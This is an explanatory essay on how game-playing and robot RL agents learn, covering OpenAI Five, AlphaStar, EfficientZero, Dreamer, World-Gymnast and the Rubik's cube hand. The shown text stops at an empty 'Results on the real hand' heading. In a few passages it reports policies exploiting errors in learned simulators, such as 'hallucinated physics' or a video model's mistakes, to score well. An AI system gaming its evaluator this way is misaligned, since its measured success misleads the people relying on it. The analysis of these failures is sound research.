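OpenAI gave the agent a *shaped reward*, which adds points for events that usually help a player win, so the agent did not have to learn from wins and losses alone. Winning earned 5 points, destroying an enemy tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and gaining gold or experience earned small amounts. A hero's death subtracted 1. The researchers chose these values at the start from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed them little afterward. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two sides could not both gain by avoiding a fight.

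Sharing the points within a team raised another problem. If each hero kept its own points, it would learn quickly but selfishly. If all five shared equally, a hero would often receive points for something a teammate had done. The team therefore gave hero i the reward

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where ρ_i is now the hero's own points, ρ̄ is the team average, and τ is a setting they called "team spirit". They raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. In tests, low values worked best at the very beginning.

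Berner and colleagues also tried rewarding only wins and losses. They rated agents on the TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The win-or-lose agent reached 155, well above the hand-written bot at about 105 but below the version that beat the world champions, at 254. It needed far more experience than agents with the shaped reward. Its run was small, so we don't know how good it would have become with the full budget. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI found that learning from wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and ended at a lower level.

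The shaped reward was a slightly inaccurate guide to winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent beat the original in about 55% of games. It earned almost the same shaped reward as the original, which is probably why training had never produced the improvement.

The team also randomised the game to make the agent explore. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place, so they learned to avoid it and never went near it even when they were strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes close to zero, so that weak heroes occasionally won and learned that the fight was worthwhile. The team also varied the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold, the line-ups and the items. An agent from March 2017 could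 beat other programs but became confused against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised the units' properties in training.

Some of these measures may have been unnecessary. The agents tended to move around in a group of five, so the team assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed little benefit. The Roshan trick relied on the simulator, which let the designers make a dangerous task easy by lowering Roshan's health until the agent had learned it. Engineers can rarely weaken a real hazard in this way.

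### Surgery

During the project, Dota 2's publisher, Valve, kept releasing new versions of the game, and the team kept giving the network new inputs and actions. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the team developed methods they called *surgery* for transferring a trained network to a new version of the game or a new network design.

The simplest case is a new input, such as a timer that shows when monsters will reappear. If a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, the team added columns of zeros for the new inputs:

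$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix} = Wx$$

The enlarged network plays exactly as before, and training changes the zeros only if the new input helps. Adding new actions took more care. At first, scripts decided when a dead hero should pay gold to return to the game. When the team handed this decision to the network in every game at once, the network made it badly, adapted the rest of its play to games full of such mistakes, and became much weaker. Letting the network decide in a few games and slowly raising the share to 100% worked better.

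OpenAI performed more than twenty "surgeries" on OpenAI Five, adapting the trained agent to changes instead of restarting its training. One of them let the team switch to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the championship match. Afterward the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, most of whose experience had gone into working out that design. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Surgery had therefore saved time while the design was changing, but it left a weaker player than training from scratch did.

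### How many years of play?

In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota 2 per day on 128,000 processor cores. This is plausible, because if each core ran one game at half speed, they would produce about 175 years of play a day.

Just after the championship match, OpenAI gave the total as about 45,000 years of play over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. Training every day for ten months at that rate would come to about 75,000 years. The average must therefore be per day of training, since Berner and colleagues report that training ran for only 180 days, spread over the ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, and 180 days at 250 years a day is 45,000 years.

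OpenAI's later paper on its robot hand puts OpenAI Five's playing time at 40,000 years, without explaining the difference. The gap may come from rounding, a different cut-off date or leaving out training that the team discarded. If each core ran one game, playing 250 years a day would take about 180,000 cores, slightly more than the largest number Berner and colleagues list. That slightly favours the lower total, but they don't state how many games each core ran. It is also unclear whether a game between two copies of the agent counts once or twice.

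The difference between the two totals hardly matters for most purposes. At 45 minutes per game, they equal about 470 million and 530 million games, roughly 100 times as many as in AlphaGo Zero's first run. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would build up a little over three years of playing time.

### The 2019 matches

In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of play, OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI attributes the improvement to using eight times as much computation for training, mainly by training for longer.

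OpenAI Five and its human opponents played a reduced version of Dota 2. The match allowed 17 of the full game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought OpenAI Five's items and chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities. The program received the state of the game as a list of about 16,000 numbers, while its human opponents had to click around a screen to find the same information. OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to a typical human's.

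Training with more heroes would have taken more experience, though it is hard to tell how much. In a test of early training, Berner and colleagues found that a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match. The second result is better evidence about professional-level play, since the first covers only early training, when agents are still weak.

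From April 18 to 21, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, sometimes before play began, as wins. Excluding those games, the program still won 99%. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games it lost. OpenAI wanted to know whether people could find a reliable way to beat the program, but four days is a short time to find one. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack went unnoticed for far longer. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five after the event.

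### AlphaStar: human replays and a league

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of StarCraft II players, then refined it on 16,000 wins by very strong players. At about ten minutes each, the recordings contain only around 18 years of play. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning started from this network, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The human games continued to influence training in two ways. Vinyals and colleagues penalised the agent for departing from the imitating network's action probabilities. In many games they also took the first 20 buildings and units from a human recording and gave the agent extra reward for following that opening. To show why exploration is difficult, they give the example of an agent that has learned to fight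 with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so it will stop before it learns to use them properly. Random actions are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

Self-play has a further problem in StarCraft, because strategies can beat each other in a circle. DeepMind's October announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), compares this to rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and wins more games against its latest self at each step without getting any better. Its remedy was a *league* of twelve agents in training, along with frozen copies of their earlier versions:

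- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three "races", tried to beat everyone in the league.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents and searched for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters searched for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The exploiters did not have to become good all-round players. When they had found a successful attack, training added a frozen copy to the league and often returned the exploiter to the imitating network, to look for something new. The main agents then had to learn to beat the copy. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and most of the rest against frozen ones, choosing an opponent B with a probability proportional to

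$$\big(1 - P[\text{A beats B}]\big)^p$$

where p controls how strongly an agent A concentrates on difficult opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that A beats 30% of the time comes up seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and one it always beats never comes up.

Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the twelve agents played 16,000 matches at once, for a total of 192,000. Vinyals and colleagues do not give the agents' experience in years. The often-quoted figure of "up to 200 years" per agent comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an earlier version that trained for 14 days. For the final version, the training speed and the average time between actions suggest about 1,100 years per main agent if the published speed counts reused data twice, or 2,200 if it counts that data once.

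The January version had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. But it played one race on one map and could see every visible unit at once, without moving a camera. A prototype that had to use the camera lost to MaNa. The final version used a camera, was limited to 22 actions per five seconds and played all three races. It played anonymously on the official servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players, at Grandmaster level with each race. This was a fairer test than the January matches, though the final agents played only 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games do not measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. Komincz said he could still see some weaknesses in its play.

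### How much the human games contributed

Vinyals and colleagues removed the uses of human data one at a time and rated the resulting agents. On their scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's easiest built-in bot 418 and its "Elite" bot 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
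| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with openings and unit choices from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was much worse than the easiest bot. Starting from imitation made the biggest difference, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 rating points unless human games were also used to guide the training. The league's exploiters contributed less, with both kinds together raising the rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the same simplified setting.

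These runs used one map, one match-up and at most ten billion steps, about a twentieth of what each agent had in the full training. They show only that ten billion steps, or roughly a century of play, fell far short. An agent trained without human games might have improved with twenty times the experience, although DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

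OpenAI Five used no human games apart from statistics on which items people buy, but it still drew on people's knowledge of Dota 2 through the shaped reward, the scripts and the weakened Roshan. Both laboratories could simulate far more play than any real-world project could carry out, and both still had to use human knowledge to guide their agents. This help enormously reduced the number of trials. Some of it may only have sped up learning, since a Dota 2 agent rewarded only for winning or losing also learned to play, though much more slowly.

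### Would the methods work outside games?

Both laboratories presented their games as preparation for practical problems. Vinyals and colleagues point out that self-driving cars, robots and personal assistants also have to make quick decisions with incomplete information and many possible actions, and conclude that general-purpose learning methods may have a substantial effect on such problems. In January 2019, DeepMind also suggested that league training could make AI more reliable in safety-critical fields such as energy, because it searches for ways a system can fail.

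The resemblance is real, but it covers only the difficulty of the decisions, not how the agents learned to make them. AlphaStar had 192,000 matches running at once, and its main agents became robust by losing to exploiters until they stopped losing. An exploiter for a power grid would have to cause blackouts, so it too would need a simulator, and it would find only the failures that the simulator can reproduce. Neither project faced this limit, since both trained in the actual game software. When Valve changed Dota 2, OpenAI could install the new version on every machine and resume training, but no new simulator is released when traffic or a hospital's patients change.

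Human demonstrations are not always available either. Vinyals and colleagues accept that their use of imitation works only where many recordings exist. There are plenty of recordings of people driving, but none for most new tasks.

Berner and colleagues make the narrower prediction that their methods will solve any continuous contest between two teams that can be "simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". They are extrapolating from one game, but they state the condition that most practical problems fail to meet. OpenAI also acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It suggested that this limitation might be less serious than it sounds, citing its robot hand, which it had trained entirely in simulation with the same software. It named reducing the amount of experience needed as a next challenge for the field.

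## EfficientZero and Dreamer: agents that learn their own simulator

OpenAI Five discarded nearly all of its experience after using it once, so one could fairly argue that its 45,000 years of play reflect a wasteful algorithm and that trial and error needs far fewer trials. A person who has watched a ball bounce off a paddle a few times can think through the next shot without playing it. Several research groups have built agents that do something similar. The agents use a small amount of real play to train a *world model*, a simulator learned from data, and then plan or practise inside it.

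### MuZero and EfficientZero

MuZero keeps AlphaGo Zero's tree search but replaces the rules of the game with neural networks. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, describe the three networks that make up the model:

$$s_t = \mathcal{H}(o_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{r}_t = \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$$

H turns the screen o into a list of numbers s, the hidden state. G predicts the hidden state that follows an action a, and R predicts the reward. To look ahead, the program applies G repeatedly and scores a line of k imagined actions by

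$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{i}\,\hat{r}_{t+i} + \gamma^{k} v_{t+k}$$

which adds the predicted rewards along the line to v, the network's estimate of what comes after it. AlphaGo Zero needed exact rules so that it could return to the same position 1,600 times before each move. MuZero does this in its hidden state, so the real game only has to run forwards.

Learning a model does not by itself reduce how much experience an agent needs. MuZero, for example, did poorly when Ye and colleagues gave it only two hours of play per game. They traced this to three weaknesses, changed the program to address each one, and called the result EfficientZero.

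MuZero's model learns only from rewards, value estimates and search results, which provide little training signal when rewards are rare. EfficientZero also compares each predicted hidden state with the one that its representation network, H, computes from the actual next screen. This comparison gives the model hundreds of numbers to correct after every action.

EfficientZero's second change is to predict the sum of the rewards along an imagined line of play directly, without predicting each one. This helps because small errors in timing add up along the line. In Pong, for example, a player who stands still will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict exactly which frame the point will be lost in.

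The third change makes old data usable. Recordings from early in training come from when the agent played badly, so their later rewards are a poor guide to how the current agent would do. EfficientZero takes only the first few rewards from an old recording, then runs a new search from that point with its current networks. OpenAI met a similar problem with Dota 2, where reusing data slowed learning.

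### Two hours of play per game

The usual test of learning from little experience is Atari 100k, which covers 26 Atari games. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each game. Every action lasts four frames, so this comes to 1.85 hours at normal speed. Researchers then convert the agent's score to a percentage:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

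Random play scores 0% and the human player scores 100%. The human also had about two hours to get used to each game, but people bring a lot of other experience to it.

EfficientZero's mean score was 194%, and its median was 109%. DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, had reached 220% and 96% on the same games with 500 times as much play, about 925 hours per game. Removing the comparison of hidden states cut EfficientZero's mean to 88%, while removing either of the other changes left it at nearly 150%.

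EfficientZero's results varied widely across the 26 games, and it beat the human in 14 of them. In Breakout it scored 414 points to the human's 30.5, or about 1,430%, and that game accounts for 55 of the 194 percentage points in the average. In Private Eye, where the player searches many scenes for clues, it scored 97 points and the human scored 69,571.

Later work has raised the scores. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) gives the figures for BBF, EfficientZero V2 and STORM below.

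| Agent | Use of a learned model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times as much play | None | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero | Plans in it | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | Plans in it | 194% | 109% |
| STORM | Practises in it | 127% | 58% |
| BBF | None | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Plans in it | 243% | 129% |

Among newer agents that practise in a learned model, *Simulus* (2025) reports an average of 165% for the agent of that name, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports 134% for EMERALD. Small differences between such figures mean little, since *Simulus* reports an average of 112% for DreamerV3, an agent described below, while *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 125%.

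BBF's score complicates the case for world models, because BBF neither plans nor practises in one. It uses a large network, periodically resets part of it to prevent overfitting, and learns from each recording many times. At its best setting it updates the network eight times per action, while DQN updates once every four actions. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates. With the top and bottom quarters of the results left out, the average rose from 84% to 96%. The combined system used the same two hours of play but about eight times as much computing.

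However, BBF trains its network to predict its own future hidden states. Ye and colleagues describe the comparison in EfficientZero as very similar to an earlier version of that technique, and this comparison was the change that improved EfficientZero the most. Much of the saving may therefore come from learning to predict the game, whether or not the agent plans with its predictions.

The sceptic is largely right about these games, since most of DQN's 925 hours were unnecessary. But Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games need no advanced exploration or memory. The set excludes Montezuma's Revenge, which took Go-Explore hundreds of millions of frames. Nobody has shown a similar reduction in Dota 2, and even a 500-fold reduction would leave OpenAI Five with 90 years of play. The two-hour limit also doesn't count the runs researchers needed to design and tune the algorithm.

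### Dreamer's imagined trials

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, uses its world model as a place to practise. MuZero consults its model before each move, while Dreamer trains a policy on imagined trials and then lets the policy act directly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, describe the cycle that it shares with several other agents:

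1. Play the real game for a while and record the results.
2. Train the model on the recordings. The model learns to reproduce the screen and to predict the rewards and whether the game continues.
3. Start imagined trials in the model, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the policy on them.
4. Return to the real game with the better policy.

Dreamer runs its imagined trials in a hidden state, so it doesn't have to draw every frame. These trials have most of the advantages of a hand-written simulator, and the agent can restart them from any recorded moment.

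DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps such as gathering wood and making better and better tools. It had no recordings of human players to learn from, but it still played the real game, in the 64 parallel copies mentioned in the background section. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also obtained diamonds, and it trained entirely on recordings of games somebody had already played, without playing the live game itself.

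### World-Gymnast: a robot trained inside a video model

Minecraft is software, so an engineer who needs more play can run more copies. A learned model is more valuable for a physical robot, because an accurate simulator of a kitchen is hard to write and real attempts are slow. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's policy inside a video model that had learned from recordings of many real robots.

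The policy is a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", and outputs movements. Training starts from a single photograph. The policy chooses movements and the video model generates the frames that should follow, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, then classifies the video as a success or failure at the task. The reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

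Sharma and colleagues run eight imagined attempts from the same photograph and score attempt k by

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average reward of the eight and σ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, those two get about +1.6 and the failures about −0.5. Training then uses these scores to adjust the policy by a version of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and training skips the group. The method depends on resetting the scene to exactly the same state eight times, which a person could hardly do with real objects on a table.

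Sharma and colleagues then tested the policy on real robots, with 50 attempts per task. They compared it with the same network trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the robot, and with the starting network, which had only imitated human demonstrations.

| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
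| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The video model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER training included digital copies of these tasks. This is good evidence that a learned simulator can be more useful than a hand-built one. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from more realistic images or physics, because the training also differed in other ways. In SIMPLER, the starting network completed tasks so rarely that Sharma and colleagues had to give points for partial progress, and the two versions practised on different sets of tasks.

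Some of their other gains are harder to interpret. Adding new written instructions to the training raised the success rate from 74% to 81%, but they measured this inside the video model, where a policy that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes would also do well.

They also collected about 100 real attempts per task and used them to improve the video model. With further training in the improved model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of real attempts. Those few hundred attempts needed real robots, but they are a tiny number next to the game-playing systems' budgets. (A later section covers robots that learn entirely on hardware.)

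### What happens when the model stops learning

Dreamer and similar agents keep correcting their models with new play. Lu and colleagues tested how good the models are without this correction. They trained five agents on Pong, froze each agent's finished model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Then they tried each new policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy, trained only in the frozen model |
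|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original policies had come close to a perfect score, but new policies trained in the models all failed to learn the game. When Lu and colleagues let an outside policy play in the models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and paddles did not respond to the controls. They trained each agent only once, so the exact scores may be unreliable. But they found the same pattern when they tested four of the agents on the whole Atari 100k set, where the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 of the 26 games.

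One explanation is that the model only needs to be accurate near the situations the agent currently encounters. If the policy drifts into a region where the model is wrong, the next round of real play exposes the mistake and the model learns from it. A new policy starts somewhere else and never gets this correction. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the original policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got slightly worse, and Simulus did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

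The balls vanish for a simpler reason. Pong's ball covers only a few pixels, so a model that loses it still reproduces almost the entire screen correctly. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's region, and policies trained in four of the five models improved, but the best average was still only −1.0. A person also had to specify which object mattered. This is easy in Pong but difficult when nobody knows in advance which detail will cause a failure.

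### How an optimiser exploits errors

Random errors in a model don't cancel out, because the agent looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will have an estimated value of about 2.5, all of it error. A more thorough search makes this worse, since it examines more actions and finds larger errors.

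Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of overestimation in agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. As he made the recordings fewer and less varied, the agents predicted more success for themselves but performed badly. In another test, he removed every leftward move from the recordings of a simple maze. The standard method overvalued the moves it had never seen and failed to reach either of two goals. A cautious version, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, reached both goals.

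This caution limits the damage, but it also steers the agent away from actions that might be better than any in the recordings. Jeen found that his cautious agents trained on poor recordings still did far worse than ordinary agents trained on good ones.

Long imagined trials make this problem worse because each prediction starts from the one before it. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, about a third of its 40-step trials will contain one. (The section on the robot hand gives a bound on how much harm such errors can do.) Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" in video models, and recommend rigorous safety checks before using such policies where mistakes are dangerous.

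More careful training cannot make up for failures missing from the data. If the operators of a water-treatment plant have never given a serious overdose of a chemical, their records don't show what an overdose does. A model trained on those records will still predict the effect, and its prediction may be reassuring. Atari agents lose constantly during their two hours of play, so their models have plenty of failures to learn from. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of learned stand-ins for real environments, warns that a confidently wrong one can be worse than none.

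### Will learned simulators repeat the game results?

Jeen argues that they will not if engineers simply train today's agents inside them. He says every famous success relied on a practically perfect simulator, which is possible for a game because people wrote its rules. A learned simulator will always be imperfect, because its data cover only some of the possible situations and its network only approximates those. Conventional agents handle such errors badly because they adapt closely to the peculiarities of the world they trained in. Unlearning these habits can take millions of real interactions, if it is possible at all.

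Jeen considers a counterargument to his own position, drawn from Huh and colleagues. They observed that the internal representations of image and language networks become more alike as the networks grow, and proposed that the networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, simulators should keep getting closer to the real world as they grow, until an agent trained in simulation can move straight to the real world. Jeen responds by citing Javed and Sutton, who expect the world to remain too large for any agent to model fully. More computing power brings sharper sensors and more capable agents, which a simulator must then reproduce as well.

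Jeen leaves the question open. Even if Huh and colleagues are right, their evidence is that networks increasingly agree with each other. Networks trained on similar records could agree about how a plant normally runs and still all be wrong about the overdose.

A better reply, at least for now, is that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect if the agent keeps checking it against reality. Jeen's own experiments support this. He built a heating and ventilation controller that began with no data, experimented for three hours and then ran a simulated building for a year, updating its model daily. After three hours, the model's predictions were hardly better than an untrained network's. In one of three simulated buildings, the controller still produced 31% lower emissions than a standard rule-based one, while keeping the temperature within limits on more than 99% of days. The rule-based controller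 had lower emissions in the other two.

World-Gymnast's improvement after a few hundred real attempts supports the same conclusion. Neither result contradicts Jeen, because neither system trained only in a fixed model and then performed at a superhuman level. Checking a model against reality also means making some mistakes in the real world. A building that is too cold for an afternoon or a robot that drops an eggplant does little harm, so in these cases the designers could safely use real-world results to correct the model.

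## The Rubik's cube robot hand: from 13,000 simulated years to one real hand

In 2019 OpenAI announced a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Its control policy was trained entirely in simulation, for about 13,000 simulated years, with the same algorithm and software as OpenAI Five. Nobody has exact rules for how a rubber fingertip slides over a plastic cube, so the project tested whether a huge amount of practice in a slightly inaccurate simulation can prepare a policy for the real world.

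OpenAI started the project in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving the cube two months later, in July. A year after that, the real hand could still only turn a solid block. In October 2019, 27 months after the simulated hand's success, OpenAI announced that the real hand had solved the cube.

### Dividing up the task

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers. It has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, compared with 7 for a typical robot arm. An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to learn to carry out the turns. It did this with two kinds of move. A *rotation* turns the top face by 90 degrees, and a *flip* rolls the cube over to bring a different face to the top. The team rotated only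 the top face because it was far easier to turn than the others.

Every 80 milliseconds, the policy chose an adjustment for each of 20 joints. During training, it received a reward for bringing the cube closer to the next goal, gained 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 for dropping the cube. A trial ended after 50 goals, a drop or a timeout. A separate network estimated the cube's position from three cameras.

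Training ran for several months on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and used about a third as much experience as OpenAI Five. A real hand would not survive 13,000 years of practice. Dropping the cube does no harm, since a person can put it back, but moving the fingers wears out the hand. Parts broke often enough that the team worked with the manufacturer to strengthen them, and upgrades made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times as long. Real trials were also expensive, so the team tested each policy only ten times. Its two main comparisons used 120 real trials in total.

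### The reality gap

The camera network shows how wide the gap between simulation and reality can be. Akkaya and colleagues trained one version on simulated images without varying features such as lighting and colour. Its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4 degrees in simulated images but by 129 degrees in real ones, about as bad as random guessing. When the team varied the images during training, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

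Physical contact is harder to simulate than appearance. In 2018 OpenAI described several things that its simulator got wrong. The simulator treated every object as rigid, although the real hand has soft rubber fingertips and tendons that stretch. Friction is difficult to measure and changes as the hand wears. The simulator only approximated the forces between touching objects, which matter because the hand can move a cube only by touching it. The team also had a timing bug in its software, which it found after one engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues from the same policy. His faster laptop had been masking the bug.

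A standard theorem, the *simulation lemma*, limits how much damage a simulator's errors can do. Take a fixed policy and compare its average return in the simulator, V_sim, with its average return in reality, V_real. If the simulator gives the correct rewards, and every reward is between 0 and R, then

$$\left|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

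Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the simulator's largest error in predicting a single step, over all states and actions. The error for one state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state.

Suppose γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. With ε = 0.01, the simulator gives at most 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next states, because whatever it adds to one state it must take from another. At worst, a wrong next state replaces a future with the highest possible return with one that returns nothing, which loses 99 points. Each step can therefore add up to 0.005 × 99 = 0.495 points of error. With discounting, a trial counts as about 100 steps, so the bound is 49.5 points out of 100.

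This bound is a worst case, and most real errors do less harm. Suppose the real hand has a 0.5% chance at each step of dropping the cube for good, while the simulated hand never drops it. A policy that earns 100 in the simulator would then earn about 67 in reality, a serious loss but smaller than the bound allows. Shorter tasks are also safer. At γ = 0.9, where rewards more than about ten steps ahead count for little, the same ε allows an error of at most 0.45 points out of 10.

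For a physical hand, the lemma is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If a simulator always places a fingertip a tenth of a millimetre from its true position, the predicted state never matches the real one. ε then takes its maximum value of 2, and the bound rises to 9,900 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The error may still not matter, so engineers have to measure the gap by trying the policy on the robot.

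### Practising in many wrong simulators

OpenAI could not build a fully accurate simulator, so it trained policies in many varied simulations. This method, called *domain randomisation*, sets the simulator's uncertain properties, such as the friction of the fingers or the size and weight of the object, at random for each trial. A policy that can cope with all these variations may also cope with the real hand.

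In 2018 OpenAI tried this with the block. A policy trained without randomisation managed a median of 0 turns on the real hand before it dropped the block or ran out of time, and its best trial reached 6. With randomisation, the median was 13 and the best trial reached the limit of 50. Randomisation also made training longer. The policy took about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block in a fixed simulator, but about 100 years to do similarly well in the randomised one. This was practical because 6,144 processor cores produced the 100 years in 50 hours.

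Randomisation helps only if it covers the properties that matter. The randomisation settings for the block also worked for an eight-sided prism. But a policy for a ball achieved only a few turns in a row, perhaps because the team had not randomised any properties that affect rolling.

Someone also has to decide how much to vary each property. Ranges that are too narrow leave the policy unprepared for the real hand, while ranges that are too wide make the task too hard to learn. Akkaya and colleagues say that the 2018 project took a lot of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the robot. Those checks were also real-world trials, but only the engineers learned from them.

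### Letting the ranges grow

For the cube, the team automated these decisions with a method called *automatic domain randomisation*:

1. Start with a single simulator in which every property has a value based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Choose one property and set it to the edge of its current range. Choose the others at random from within their ranges.
3. Run the policy there and count the goals it reaches. Repeat until there are enough results for a reliable average.
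4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that edge outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge back in.
5. Keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges, and repeat the tests as it improves.

By the end of training, the width of the simulated cube varied from 49 to 66 millimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although for the real hand it is always 9.8. The ranges were meant to be too broad for the policy to memorise a separate solution for each simulator.

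Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth of the ranges by

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where d is the number of properties, and φ^H and φ^L are the upper and lower edges of each range. On this measure, the broadest ranges for the block task were on average at least twice as wide as the ones the team had chosen by hand.

Starting with narrow ranges also made learning faster. The team trained new policies from scratch on each of several sets of ranges that the automatic method had reached. All of them improved more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew with its ability, and the widest ranges slowed learning the most. The researchers suspect that with wide enough ranges, a new policy would never succeed often enough to learn anything.

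### How the policy adapts during a trial

A slippery cube may need a firmer grip than a rough one, but the two can look identical on camera. A policy that uses only the current observation must use the same grip for both. OpenAI therefore gave the policy a memory, as it had done with OpenAI Five. If the cube slips after a push, the policy can use that information to choose its next movement. In the 2018 project, memory roughly doubled the number of turns the hand completed in simulation.

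The network's weights stay fixed after training, so any adaptation has to happen in this memory. Akkaya and colleagues tested for adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. This slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of the trial because the cube was already in a good position. The slow start is therefore partly due to an awkward grip as well as unfamiliar physics.

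They also trained a small network to predict the properties of the simulator from the policy's memory alone. At the start of a trial, its predictions were close to chance. After several seconds, it predicted correctly whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the cube's mass. The mass probably matters less, since the policy turns the cube slowly instead of tossing it.

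In another test, the researchers disabled a random joint in the middle of a trial. Failures rose sharply and then gradually fell as the policy adapted, though it never did as well as with an intact hand. In ordinary trials, too, the policy was more likely to drop the cube early on. Dropping a cube wastes a few seconds, but in other tasks, failing while still learning how the real world behaves could be dangerous.

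### Results on the real hand

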